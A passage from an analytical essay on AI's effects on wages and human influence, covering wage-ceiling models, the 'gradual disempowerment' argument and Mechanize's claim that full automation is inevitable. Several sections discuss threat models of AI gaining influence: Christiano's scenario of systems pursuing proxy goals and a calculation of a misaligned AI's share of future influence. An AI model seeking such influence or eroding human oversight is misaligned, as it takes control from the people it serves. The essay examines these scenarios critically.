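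Zhu presents these figures as illustrations, and *k* is the least certain of them. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, while an H100 performs roughly 10^15. If an AI system needed as many operations as a brain, the same formula would put the ceiling between $20 and $2,000 an hour. The ceiling applies only where AI can fully replace the person. A paralegal could move to other work, but would compete for it with everyone else whose wage had fallen.

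Smith's argument fits this formula. His human doctor is a fifth as productive as the AI, and the computing power for an appointment costs $2,000 because engineers would pay that much for it. The ceiling is therefore $400, which doesn't affect a doctor whose hour is worth $200. If the computing power cost $2, the ceiling would be 40 cents.

Smith and Restrepo differ mainly over whether compute will stay expensive. Smith says it will always have a high opportunity cost, because a society made rich by AI will keep finding valuable uses for it. In Restrepo's model, by contrast, when a shortage of compute limits automation, the value of an extra unit falls as supply grows, until it settles at a fixed level above zero.

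### What the models conclude

In Korinek and Suh's model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time. Automation crowds people into fewer tasks, which tends to lower wages, but the economy also builds more capital, such as computers and factories, which raises the value of the tasks only people can do.

People earn more than machines as long as there is enough human-only work to employ everyone. There is no longer enough once the share of tasks that machines can do reaches *K*/(*K* + *L*), where *K* is the amount of capital and *L* the amount of labour. Some people then have to do the same work as machines, and competition pulls everyone's wage down to what a machine earns. In one illustration with ten times as much capital as labour, wages rise until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks. They then fall by about 85 percent, even though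 machines still cannot do the last 9 percent.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | Assumption about tasks | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, and some always remain | Rise indefinitely |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
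| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of human tasks remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

With the values Korinek and Suh use, the wage "collapse" in the two AGI scenarios leaves the final wage at a little over a third of its starting level, not at zero. Labour's share of national income starts at 66 percent and shrinks towards zero as capital accumulates, while the economy settles into growth of 18 percent a year.

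Korinek warns in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that wages can collapse if automation goes too fast, even if people always keep some tasks. With the values in the simulations, this happens if machines permanently take over the remaining human tasks faster than 18 percent a year, because new capital can't build up fast enough. Wages grow fastest at 9 percent, so some automation is good for workers. A government could hold automation to that pace, but if machines could otherwise do everything, the economy would eventually give up almost all the output it could have had.

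Restrepo makes the stronger assumptions that AI can do every kind of valuable work with some finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. He divides work into bottlenecks, which the economy needs to keep growing (possibly energy, food and science), and supplementary work (possibly crafts and hospitality). In his model, a growing economy eventually automates all the bottlenecks because they would otherwise limit its growth. This reverses the consultant's argument, since the hour with the client becomes the part of the job most worth automating.

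He rejects the idea that comparative advantage would prevent this. If people did one essential task and AI did the rest, AI's output would keep expanding while people's stayed fixed. To keep growing, the economy would have to put some computing power into the human task. People could go on doing it, but their wage would depend on how much computing their work saved. Supplementary work would pay even less, below the cost of the computing needed to replace it, since otherwise firms would automate it. Total income would keep growing while wages stayed under their ceiling, so labour's share of income would fall towards zero.

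Restrepo, who sits on an economic advisory council for the AI company Anthropic, also reaches the more hopeful conclusion that if computing and human skill are the only scarce resources, total wages after AGI are at least as high as before it. If total wages fell, he reasons, a group of workers could produce more by moving to a zone without AI and working as they used to.

Restrepo's proof is less reassuring than it sounds, because the earlier economy in it uses no computing at all. In Korinek and Suh's model, which is consistent with his result, the wage under full automation equals the wage with no automation, and today's wage is well above both because machines already make workers more productive. Workers in an AI-free zone would also have to outbid the AI economy for the machines and land they need. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if other resources are scarce, though he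 expects AI to help expand the supply of some of them.

His model also describes two different routes to the same end. If computing power is the constraint, wages adjust gradually as firms find it worthwhile to automate one task after another. If the constraint is knowing how to automate a task, a breakthrough can suddenly cut the wages of everyone who does it. Workers whose tasks are still beyond AI could meanwhile earn large premiums.

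### Deciding, checking and supervising

Narayanan describes which tasks people might keep. In his AI as Normal Technology keynote, he divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that someone can answer for. AI is reducing the time spent writing code, which he estimates was only about a third of the work. At that share, eliminating it entirely would raise output by at most half. He thinks the other two parts are growing to fill the time saved, and that most mental work will change in the same way. He expects people to be more like crane operators, directing a machine that does the heavy lifting.

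He expects AI to improve fastest at tasks whose results are easy to verify, such as making a program run faster. There is no comparable test of whether a program was worth writing. He therefore expects researchers to spend less time building AI systems and more time evaluating them and deciding what they should be like.

Yascha Mounk challenged this account in an interview with Narayanan for the magazine Persuasion. He asked why AI agents couldn't learn, within three, five or ten years, to judge which problems are worth solving and to test code against a company's needs. New companies might organise themselves around AI from the start and need much less human judgment.

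Korinek and Suh give a further reason for doubt by arguing that new jobs are usually new combinations of old tasks. Defenders of human work often point out that technology creates new jobs, and Smith notes that nobody worked in digital media marketing in 1950. Prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems, is also new, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing a request, reading the answer, judging it and choosing whether to try again, all of which people did long before AI. If machines learn to do these tasks, the new job offers no more protection than the old ones did.

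Accountability may last longer, because it doesn't depend on people being better at the work. A company might need someone to answer for a product even if an AI system had checked it more carefully than any employee could. That would preserve some jobs, though perhaps not many, since one person could answer for the work of many machines.

Narayanan's case is also partly about what work people should keep doing themselves. He calls automated peer review, the vetting of research before publication, a trap because it would give AI systems control over the direction of research. That is a reason not to automate peer review, but it doesn't show that machines couldn't do it. He also accepts that keeping people in charge might become impossible in the distant future.

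Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that the two camps disagree largely because economists treat weak links as serious constraints on growth. He cites Jones and Tonetti's estimates that AI will raise output by only 4 percent by 2040 and that explosive growth might not become noticeable until after 2100. Korinek and Suh show that the outcome for wages depends on whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. If there is no limit, and machines take over tasks slowly enough, wages can rise forever. If there is a limit, as there may be because the brain has finite computing power, wages eventually collapse. The disagreement is over whether there will always be essential work that AI can't do affordably, and enough of it to employ most people.

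## The case that human influence erodes through ordinary decisions

When an employer no longer needs a worker, she loses her wages and the bargaining power that came from being able to quit. The erosion view is mostly about the loss of bargaining power. People who hold it argue that governments and companies have served the public reasonably well partly because they couldn't run without the public. Many separate decisions to use AI, each sensible on its own, could end that dependence without anyone choosing to end it.

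Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, contrast this process with the abrupt AI takeover that most writing on AI catastrophe describes. The careers advice group behind 80,000 Hours' *Gradual Disempowerment* breaks their argument into six claims:

1. Large social systems, such as economies and governments, serve human interests fairly well.
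2. Several things keep them that way, including votes, consumer demand and their reliance on human work and thought.
3. Systems that rely less on people and more on AI will serve people less well.
4. AI may beat people to important roles partly because it pursues its instructions more ruthlessly, which would make matters worse.
5. When one system stops serving people, others become more likely to follow.
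6. People could therefore lose power gradually, perhaps for good, and in the extreme case die out.

Historians and economists can check the first two claims against the record. People have become richer, longer-lived and far more numerous, despite wars and pollution. The other four claims are mainly predictions, and there is less evidence for those later in the list.

### Being needed

People exert explicit influence when they vote, choose what to buy or go on strike. They also have implicit influence because institutions need them. A government that wants to fire on a crowd needs soldiers who will shoot, and a bank that wants to cheat its customers needs clerks who will keep quiet.

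In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP and labour's share of income is about 60 percent. People pay for much of what they buy out of their wages, so if labour's share collapsed, that spending would have to be funded by dividends or state benefits, or it would shrink.

A strike depends on both kinds of influence. Workers call it deliberately, but it works only if the employer needs them. Elections also depend on implicit influence, though less obviously. A president who loses can refuse to leave, and the outcome then depends largely on whether officials and soldiers still obey.

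Economies need people today, but it is harder to show that this need protects them. Slave owners needed labour as much as any employer, yet the people they enslaved had little influence because they could refuse to work only at terrible risk. Pensioners do no paid work but have plenty of political influence because they vote. A defender of the erosion view could answer that pensioners live among institutions that grew up around working people, and that these might not survive if nobody worked. That could be right, but it is untested because no society has done without human work.

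### Why people would hand over the work

Three of the four pressures to adopt AI that Kulveit and colleagues describe are competition, scale and gaps in regulation. An insurer whose software settles claims in minutes, for example, will take customers from one whose staff need a week. A claims assessor takes years to train, while a company can run as many copies of a trained AI system as its computers can handle. Employment law limits how an insurer treats its assessors, but fewer rules apply to software that does the same job.

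The fourth pressure is called anticipatory disinvestment. If students expect machines to take over claims assessment, they won't train for it, and employers who expect the same won't teach it. A few years later there are fewer good assessors to hire, and the software looks better by comparison. This can happen even if the original expectation was wrong, although a shortage of assessors would also raise their pay and attract some people back.

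In 80,000 Hours' *Gradual Disempowerment*, the first people to adopt AI gain power. A financial firm's trading system beats human traders, politicians win elections with the help of AI advisers, and their rivals copy them. Later, a board overrules its AI system, and the share price falls because the system had the better strategy. Officials discover that they don't understand a public service well enough to change it. People make the decision at every step, as the choice view says, and most of the decisions benefit the people who make them.

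*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with the chatbot Claude, suggests that people compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are more efficient, even though their work reflects human values less well, human influence could start to decline before any AI works unaided.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano anticipated much of this in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). He argued that machine learning is best at improving what people can measure, so it would tend to improve the measure instead of achieving the real aim. A police force might reduce reported crimes without reducing crime. In Christiano's account, people lose control because AI systems pursue the wrong goals. Kulveit and his co-authors make the stronger claim that people could lose control even if every system did what its owner wanted.

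### Two firms and a penalty

Suppose two insurers use AI to decide claims, and each can keep or drop the staff who review the AI's decisions. The table shows one insurer's annual earnings in millions of dollars. The other insurer faces the same choice.

| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps review** | 10 | 4 |
| **Firm drops review** | 14 | 7 |

A firm that drops human review saves money, cuts its prices and takes customers from its rival. If both firms drop it, neither gains customers from the other, and both bear the losses from mistakes that reviewers would have caught.

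Each firm earns more by dropping review, whatever its rival does. It earns 14 instead of 10 if the rival keeps review, and 7 instead of 4 if the rival drops it. Economists call such a choice a dominant strategy. Both firms drop review and earn 7 each, although they would have earned 10 if both had kept it. Review ends without either manager making a mistake or AI taking control of anything.

A good reply in defense of the choice view is that a government can change the payoffs. Suppose it fines a firm 5 for dropping review. If its rival keeps review, a firm now earns 10 by keeping it and 9 by dropping it. If its rival drops review, the firm earns 4 by keeping it and 2 by dropping it. Keeping review is now the dominant strategy, so both firms keep it, each earns 10, and neither pays the fine.

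The erosion view's answer is that firms influence the fine. Suppose lobbyists get it cut to 2. A firm that drops review then earns 12 instead of 10 if the other firm keeps it, and 5 instead of 4 if the other firm drops it. Both firms therefore drop review again and earn 5 each after the fine, which is less than they earned with no regulation. In this example, the fine has to be more than 4 to make each firm keep review whatever the other does.

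But both insurers earn 10 under the high fine and 5 under the low one, so if they understood their situation they would lobby for the high one. Somebody else has to want the low fine, or the insurers have to be short-sighted. A company that sells the software to both insurers might profit whenever they dismiss their reviewers. An insurer that expected to drop review a year before its rival would earn 12 that year, which might persuade a manager whose bonus depended on it to support the low fine. The example shows that competition can defeat good intentions and that a weak rule can be useless, but it doesn't show that companies will weaken the rules.

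### Poorer, or only less important

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose all income goes to people at first, and the economy then grows tenfold while their income only doubles. They are twice as rich but relatively disempowered, because their share of income has fallen to a fifth and companies have less reason to care what they want. Disempowerment becomes absolute when people can no longer get what they need, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Noah Smith's fear that people might go the way of horses is of this absolute kind.

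Some people might accept a loss of influence if they still lived well. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that a society controlled by benevolent AI systems could look like a utopia in which people flourish. But their comfort would depend on decisions they couldn't change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the permanent loss of meaningful influence as a catastrophe even if people remain numerous and prosperous. It also acknowledges that deciding which kinds of influence matter is partly a value judgment.

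### How losses could spread

A government that lives on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its people healthy, educated and employed. If wages shrink, so does that reason. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, reproduce a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from taxes on work, as a share of GDP:

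(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε is an elasticity that governs how much work remains to be taxed. If labour gets 60 percent of income and ε is 0.5, the limit is about 46 percent of GDP. If labour's share falls to 10 percent, the limit falls to about 9.5 percent. The government would then need another source of money, probably the AI companies, whose owners would gain influence over it.

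David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the disempowerment paper, told 80,000 Hours that many citizens might become something like full-time activists if their only income were a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. Their only way to get ahead would be to persuade the government to pay their group more. He also thought the public might come to see spending on humans as irresponsible when the same resources could support millions of virtual beings who were more sympathetic.

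Cultural change could make people more willing to accept losing influence. The researcher Tom Davidson, who has doubts about other parts of the argument, calls its point about culture great in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Until now, cultures have had to keep people productive, because people who produced nothing could not survive. If machines did all the work, beliefs and habits that made people unproductive could spread without that limit.

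*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and argues that people can notice losing economic or political power, but not losing control of their culture. Culture shapes the preferences people use to judge it, so those who had lost all interest in self-government wouldn't miss governing themselves. Elections and boycotts would help little, because people use them only when they are already unhappy about something.

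It is hard to think of evidence that would count against this, because protest would only show that the capture hasn't happened yet, and contentment might mean that it has. People also complain constantly about what phones and social media have done to them, so they can notice at least some cultural changes as they happen.

Kulveit and colleagues think losses of human influence in the economy, culture and the state may reinforce one another. AI companies with more money could buy more political influence and produce more of what people watch. People who grew used to AI would hand over more work, and a government that depended on the revenue would hesitate to intervene. But the same connections could also protect people. Voters who valued human work could elect a government that taxed AI companies and paid for human jobs. Rich companies have influenced governments for centuries, but a self-reinforcing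 loss of human influence across all three systems is still a conjecture.

### The comparison with oil states

Countries that rely on oil revenue are the closest real parallel. A government funded by oil doesn't need its people's work, so it has less reason to bargain with them. Irwin and colleagues name Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states that earn most of their income from oil, and argue that a state funded by taxes from AI would likewise lose its incentive to look after its citizens.

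The comparison works better for political power than for living standards. Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy, but it has spent heavily on public jobs and services for its citizens. This looks like relative disempowerment and gives little support to the prediction that people would go hungry. Even on political power, the record is mixed. Norway was already a democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it still is one. Venezuela held competitive elections for four decades while relying heavily on oil revenue. Established institutions can apparently survive oil wealth.

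In another respect, the comparison understates the danger. Oil states still need people to serve as soldiers, police and civil servants. If AI could do those jobs too, a government could become more independent of its people than any oil state has been.

Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax. AI companies commonly charge by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, and the tax would be a surcharge on that bill. Governments would collect it where customers use the AI, so countries without AI companies would also get revenue. The researchers want the tax passed before governments lose the incentive to pass it.

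The tax could cover the budget shortfall without solving the political problem. A government that depended on it would have a reason to encourage as much AI use as possible, much as an oil state has a reason to keep pumping. Citizens would be safer if they also had a firm legal claim to the money.

### Owners and obedient machines

Some of the best objections to *Gradual Disempowerment* come from its readers on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI researchers write. One commenter accepted that society relies on human labour to stay aligned with human interests, but expected power to end up with a few people rather than leave human hands altogether. The commenter argued that AI-run companies would still have shareholders, who would receive most of the profits even if, like many shareholders now, they had little idea what the companies were doing. The commenter also asked what would stop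 a politician from winning an election by pointing out that everyone was starving while the government built gold statues to AI gods.

One of the paper's authors replied that serious disempowerment could occur even if the protections the commenter relied on never failed completely. The author expected rights for AI systems to be their most important weak point and the first to give way. Presumably an AI system that could own property would not need to pass its profits to shareholders.

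Formal ownership can also continue after the owner has lost control. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King doesn't decide how the government spends the money. English kings lost their power through open conflict, though, and shareholders might also resist. Parliament's side fought a civil war and executed Charles I in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688.

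For someone who owns no shares, it may make little difference whether a few owners hold all the power or nobody does. Another commenter assigned about a 40 percent probability to an outcome that included both gradual disempowerment and extreme concentration of power. The remedies differ, however, because a government can tax owners or break up their companies if they are in charge, but if nobody is, it is much less clear whom the government should act against.

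Another objection is that the problem would disappear if developers could make each AI system do what its user wants, at little extra cost. Someone who disliked where society was heading could ask an AI system what to do about it, and the system could help people organise. A sceptic answered that an AI system built to satisfy people's preferences won't supply wisdom that they lack. If someone would rather avoid causing trouble, an obedient assistant will help them avoid it. The two insurers could also own perfectly obedient software and still drop their reviewers. But good AI advisers might help them see that they both needed the higher fine, so obedience would probably help but not be enough.

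The same discussion quotes a calculation by Christiano that counts against the most extreme version of his earlier warning. Suppose people have 99 percent of the world's resources and an AI system with different goals has 1 percent. The AI system uses all of its resources to gain influence over the future, while people use a tenth of theirs. Its share of that influence is 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9 percent. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss that leaves people with most of the influence. But the result depends on people keeping most of the resources, which they won't do if the erosion view is right.

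### Whether people would let it happen

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual scenarios in general for showing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Every feedback loop in them worsens the danger. He calls this technological determinism because the people in them only look on.

Jedlička has plenty of historical examples of people actively resisting new technology. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike and tried to sabotage training data, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to get rules on its use. Jedlička adds that the workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier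 groups. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", who depend on the industry for their living, and the people it has displaced.

He also expects events to differ by region. The European Union has strong protections for workers, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over its economy, so either might limit the damage. This is a serious problem for the prediction that the loss will be "global and permanent", since one large region that kept human influence would refute it. That region would still have to compete with the others, though, and would face the insurers' problem on a larger scale.

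Jedlička proposes the idea of a "social singularity". A technological singularity is the supposed point at which AI advances beyond all previous limits. A social singularity would occur when people's reactions to that prospect became strong enough to change how companies develop and use AI, possibly before the technology arrived. If enough people believed warnings that they were about to lose their influence, they might use it in time to prevent the loss.

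He is right that a passive public is unlikely, but resistance often fails. He admits that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and the machines did spread. Lock-in, one of the mechanisms he says the gradual scenarios neglect, even strengthens their case, because it makes a choice hard to reverse once people have built around it. His example is the British Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a dispute over how far apart to lay the rails of a railway. Parliament had a real choice, but every mile of track laid afterwards made that choice more expensive to reverse.

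The charge of determinism is also partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues describe where present incentives lead, but propose ways to change course, such as measuring how much influence people still have, requiring human oversight and taxing AI revenue. Jedlička says that his framework isn't a complete predictive model. He accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a revolt interrupted them, and that a failed revolt could entrench the existing order.

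The least certain part of the erosion view is the claim that people could never regain lost influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines permanent disempowerment as losing influence and never again having a realistic way to restore it, and points out that depending on AI need not lead to either. For example, people depend completely on electricity but can still vote out a government that mismanages the grid.

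According to Jedlička, Kulveit and his co-authors assume that security forces equipped with AI could hold off a revolution. Their prediction that humans will lose influence permanently relies heavily on this assumption. Revolutions have often succeeded because soldiers refused to fire, and no government can yet do without soldiers. If governments one day can, a revolt that would have succeeded earlier might fail.

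## The case that full automation cannot be prevented

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of the AI start-up Mechanize, also expect competition to push people out of work, but they think nobody can stop it or should try. In *The future of AI is already written*, they argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the course of civilisation "to a first approximation". They compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way.

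Their argument about AI starts with the example of cleaning. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms without any cleaners. They think the same is true of virtually every job, so companies will build AI agents that replace workers because these will be more useful than tools that assist workers. In their view, the only real choice is whether to hasten this or leave it to others. They have an interest in the answer, since their company is dedicated to "the full automation of the economy", as Luke Drago points out in *Technocalvinism*, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs.

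Those who argue that full automation cannot be prevented cite three kinds of historical evidence. First, inventors often make the same discovery independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both found the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Second, isolated societies arrive at similar solutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, currency and tax officials, as Spain did. Third, governments have often failed to contain useful technologies. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad.

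### Older versions of the argument

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Heilbroner (1967) tested Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with a feudal lord and the steam-mill one with an industrial capitalist. He thought societies that develop productive technology do so in a fixed order, because each stage needs the knowledge and skills of the one before. Hero of Alexandria devised a steam engine in antiquity, but it remained a toy, and even James Watt struggled in the eighteenth century to get a piston to fit its cylinder. Like the founders of Mechanize, Heilbroner cited simultaneous discovery, but he said his evidence made the idea plausible without proving it.

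He also thought technological determinism belonged to a particular historical period, when markets and science drove technology while public control of it was still rudimentary. He expected the problem to last until people had far more control over technology than they had in 1967.

The political theorist Langdon Winner studied the fear of technology out of control in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). According to Mars Hill Audio, the book uses the term "reverse adaptation" for how people adjust their ends to suit the technical means they have. For example, a school that wanted its pupils to write well might come to want whatever its marking software could score. The teachers would still be choosing, but the software would have changed what they chose.

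In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued that military and economic competition determines which technologies spread, even where individuals are free to choose. A kingdom can refuse firearms, but if neighbours who have them conquer it, the whole region ends up with firearms. This argument is more useful than the comparison with a stream because it suggests when determinism should fail. If rivals can't conquer or bankrupt a society that abstains from a technology, or if they abstain too, the pressure to adopt it is much weaker.

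Barnett and his co-founders treat four claims as one: that someone will invent a technology, that everyone will deploy it, that its timing is fixed, and that its social result is fixed. The evidence is much better for the first claim than for the others.

### Whether someone will invent it

Simultaneous discovery is good evidence that individual inventors seldom matter much. If Bell had never lived, Gray would probably have invented the telephone. But Hall and Héroult, who independently invented the same process for smelting aluminum, had the same chemistry to draw on, so their case is little evidence of what a society with different science or priorities would have invented. Lists of simultaneous inventions also leave out technologies that nobody has invented.

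Isolated civilisations are a better test, but the evidence from them is mixed. Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but not on carts. Some historians blame a lack of suitable animals. He replies that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas, who did have llamas, loaded goods onto the animals' backs. The Aztec example supports the claim that people will invent what they can, but counts against the claim that they will then put it to practical use.

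Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. Drago replies that the AI industry grew out of choices that weren't obviously profitable, such as Google publishing the design behind today's language models. Those choices probably affected when such models arrived more than whether they arrived at all.

No machine can yet do every job, so the case that one is inevitable has to rest on a view of history. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), published nine months before the Mechanize essay, sets out three beliefs a person must hold to expect that AGI is coming and will transform society. They are that intelligence without biology is possible and recognisable, that the historical process will stay much the same over the long term, and that technology will keep advancing exponentially.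 Anyone who calls the transformation inevitable has to be certain of all three.

People who extend historical curves into the future have a poor record, whether they predict endless growth or a plateau. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Theodore Modis, a critic of such predictions, preferred curves that level off, and in 2005 he expected internet use to settle at around 72 percent. It is now about 92 percent in the United States.

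This objection is a good reason to doubt that full automation is certain, but only a weak reason to doubt that it is very likely. AI has advanced quickly since Fisher and Severini wrote, which makes it easier to believe that someone will eventually build machines able to do almost any job.

### Whether everyone will deploy it

Barnett and colleagues accept that governments have held back nuclear power, but they say this was easy because coal, gas and rivers also produce electricity. They consider nuclear weapons a better test because nothing else is nearly as powerful, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. Most countries, however, have never built them. Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning is an exception so far, but say cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a meaningful advantage. They conclude that bans fail when a technology offers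 "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages".

Drago objects that nothing could refute the claim that societies can't do without technologies that have decisive advantages, because if a society does without a technology, a determinist can always say that its advantages weren't decisive. He is right if people judge the advantages only after seeing what the society did. Barnett and colleagues could answer him by saying in advance how large an advantage makes restraint impossible, but they don't.

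They predict fairly clearly that any nation that rejects AI will quickly fall far behind. That may well be true, but a country could use AI in its factories and laboratories and still reserve its courts and primary schools for human staff. It would not be fully automated, and it would give up some output, though perhaps not very much.

The cleaning example is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it shows only that the number of clean rooms need not depend on the number of cleaners. A hotel with fifty rooms has no use for a thousand robots, and it will choose a robot only if the robot costs less than a cleaner with good tools.

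Drago thinks AI that helps workers could compete with AI that replaces them. He compares it to solar power, which governments and investors supported before it was profitable and which became cheaper as manufacturers made more of it. He expects AI for individual workers to have more customers than AI for employers, and therefore to improve faster. He particularly wants AI systems that serve one person's interests and are trained on what that person knows. His company, Workshop Labs, is building them, so he too has a commercial interest. He admits that he can't guarantee success.

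Solar power had an advantage over these tools because a solar panel produces the same electricity as a coal plant, so customers lose little by switching once it is cheaper. An employer who buys an assistant for a worker still has to pay the worker. If the worker contributes nothing that a machine can't, the assistant will struggle to compete with full automation on price, however cheap it becomes. Drago's plan therefore depends on people keeping some knowledge or judgment that machines lack. It also depends on them acting soon, as he recognises, because people who have lost their wages can't buy the tools.

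### Whether the timing is fixed

Mechanize's founders don't consistently claim that the timing of full automation is fixed. They say that barriers can delay a technology, and their company would have little purpose if its work couldn't bring automation forward. Governments have changed the timing of other technologies. Drago's best example is the Apollo programme, in which the United States paid for technology that he thinks might otherwise have taken decades to appear.

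He calls the Mechanize position "technocalvinism", after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who will be saved, because it presents people as blameless for what they build. He is right about blame, because a person who brings a harmful change forward is partly responsible for any harm that the lost time would have prevented. He also suggests that recruiting engineers for an inevitable cause is inconsistent, as it was for Marx to call revolution a law of history and then write a pamphlet urging one. But the two are compatible, since someone can believe that a railway will reach a town eventually and still want to lay the track sooner.

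Delay can matter a great deal to the people who live through it. Barnett and colleagues, discussing cloning, treat one human generation as too short a period to learn much from. Delaying full automation by a generation would cover most of the working life of someone starting a first job today. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technodeterminist, argues that speeding up leaves society less time to adapt and prepare. It also acknowledges that delay can lead to deaths, for example if it holds back self-driving cars that would prevent fatal crashes.

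Barnett and colleagues similarly argue that automation could produce medical cures for billions of people now alive. This is their real argument for speed. It depends on whether faster automation would do more good than harm, which they discuss in two paragraphs, and has nothing to do with determinism.

Jan Kulveit, who led the work on gradual disempowerment, objects that the Mechanize essay ignores the possibility that civilisations will get better at acting deliberately. Humanity coordinates badly now, but he thinks the long-term trend is towards more intentional action. He describes a race between people who build technology for coordination and people who try to make human labour worthless as fast as possible. One sceptic replied that the improvement might take one to five centuries, while the problem is ten to fifty years away. Nobody can be confident of either figure, but if Kulveit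 is even partly right, delay is worth more than the comparison with a stream implies, because people can use the time to build institutions.

### Whether the social result is fixed

Barnett and colleagues say that certain social structures must emerge at certain stages of development, noting that the Aztecs and the Spanish both had monarchs, nobles and professional armies. But within about two years of Cortés's arrival, the Spanish and their local allies had destroyed the Aztec state. These similarities leave out what mattered most to the people living in the two societies. The conquest is better evidence for Dafoe's point about military competition.

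Heilbroner argued that machines determine what kind of workers a society needs, but not who is in charge of them. The hand-mill needed craftsmen who could largely set their own hours, and the steam-mill needed workers who arrived when the machinery started. But the Soviet Union had much the same industrial machinery as capitalist countries and no capitalists, so he thought Marx should have written "industrial manager" instead of "industrial capitalist". He was sure that computers would produce technicians and bureaucrats, but said nobody could tell whether they would work under capitalists or commissars. Similarly, full automation would mean that employers no longer needed workers, but it wouldn't determine who owned the machines or what the owners owed everyone else.

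Even when an outcome is inevitable, people can still have a lot to decide about how it happens. The reply *Water Above the Ocean* compares how British colonies became independent. It says Britain was bound to lose them eventually, but Canada and Australia left slowly and peacefully, while in India millions of people lost their homes and hundreds of thousands died.

Barnett also treats the result as uncertain in his own forecasts. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett put the chance of wages falling below subsistence at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Mechanize answers that people could live on investments, government support or charity, and that the rich already fail to prevent redistribution on a huge scale. But today's welfare states grew up while employers and governments needed workers. Barnett himself wrote that people might lose their wealth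 through expropriation or violent revolution, in which case AGI could well be bad for them.

### Agreement about pressure, disagreement about what follows

On both the erosion view and the inevitability view, firms and governments will adopt AI because their rivals do. The views differ on whether people acting together can change the incentives. In the example of the two insurers, a large enough fine made both firms keep their human reviewers. Barnett and colleagues could reply that a fine applies only in the country that imposes it, and that foreign firms would take the business. Someone who holds the erosion view could accept this and conclude that countries need an agreement.

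Whether such an agreement is possible may depend partly on whether people believe it is. Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Beliefs matter if each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. They made no difference in the insurers' case, because each insurer would drop its reviewers whatever it expected the other to do.

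Suppose two AI companies each value holding back together at 10, racing alone at 8, racing together at 5 and being left behind at 2. If a company thinks its rival will race with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10 − 8*p* and racing is worth 8 − 3*p*, so it races if *p* is above 0.4. An essay that raised both companies' estimates of *p* from 30 to 50 percent would lead both to race, even though both would prefer to hold back together. The numbers are invented, and real companies may prefer racing alone to holding back together, in which case changing their beliefs wouldn't help.

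The two views also disagree about how people would fare once nobody needed their work. *Water Above the Ocean* takes the technodeterminist side but shares the erosion view's fear of governments that don't need their citizens' labour. Barnett, by contrast, expects so much wealth that providing for everyone would be easy. He has also said that willingly handing power to AI systems through law and trade would probably be good, or at least morally neutral. Kulveit and his co-authors regard even a peaceful loss of power as a catastrophe, so the two sides could agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether to prevent such a loss.

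## Whether AI is replacing people where it can do their work

If the inevitability view is right, employers will replace people wherever AI can do the work. On the continued-work view, people will keep doing some work that AI could do. On the choice view, this should be most common where laws and professional rules are strict. On the erosion view, employers may also hand work to AI before it is ready, and may stop training newcomers because they expect machines to take over.

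It is hard to tell early on which of these predictions is right. If organisations need decades to reorganise around AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, replacement would be rare in 2026 even if machines eventually took every job.

### How many firms use AI

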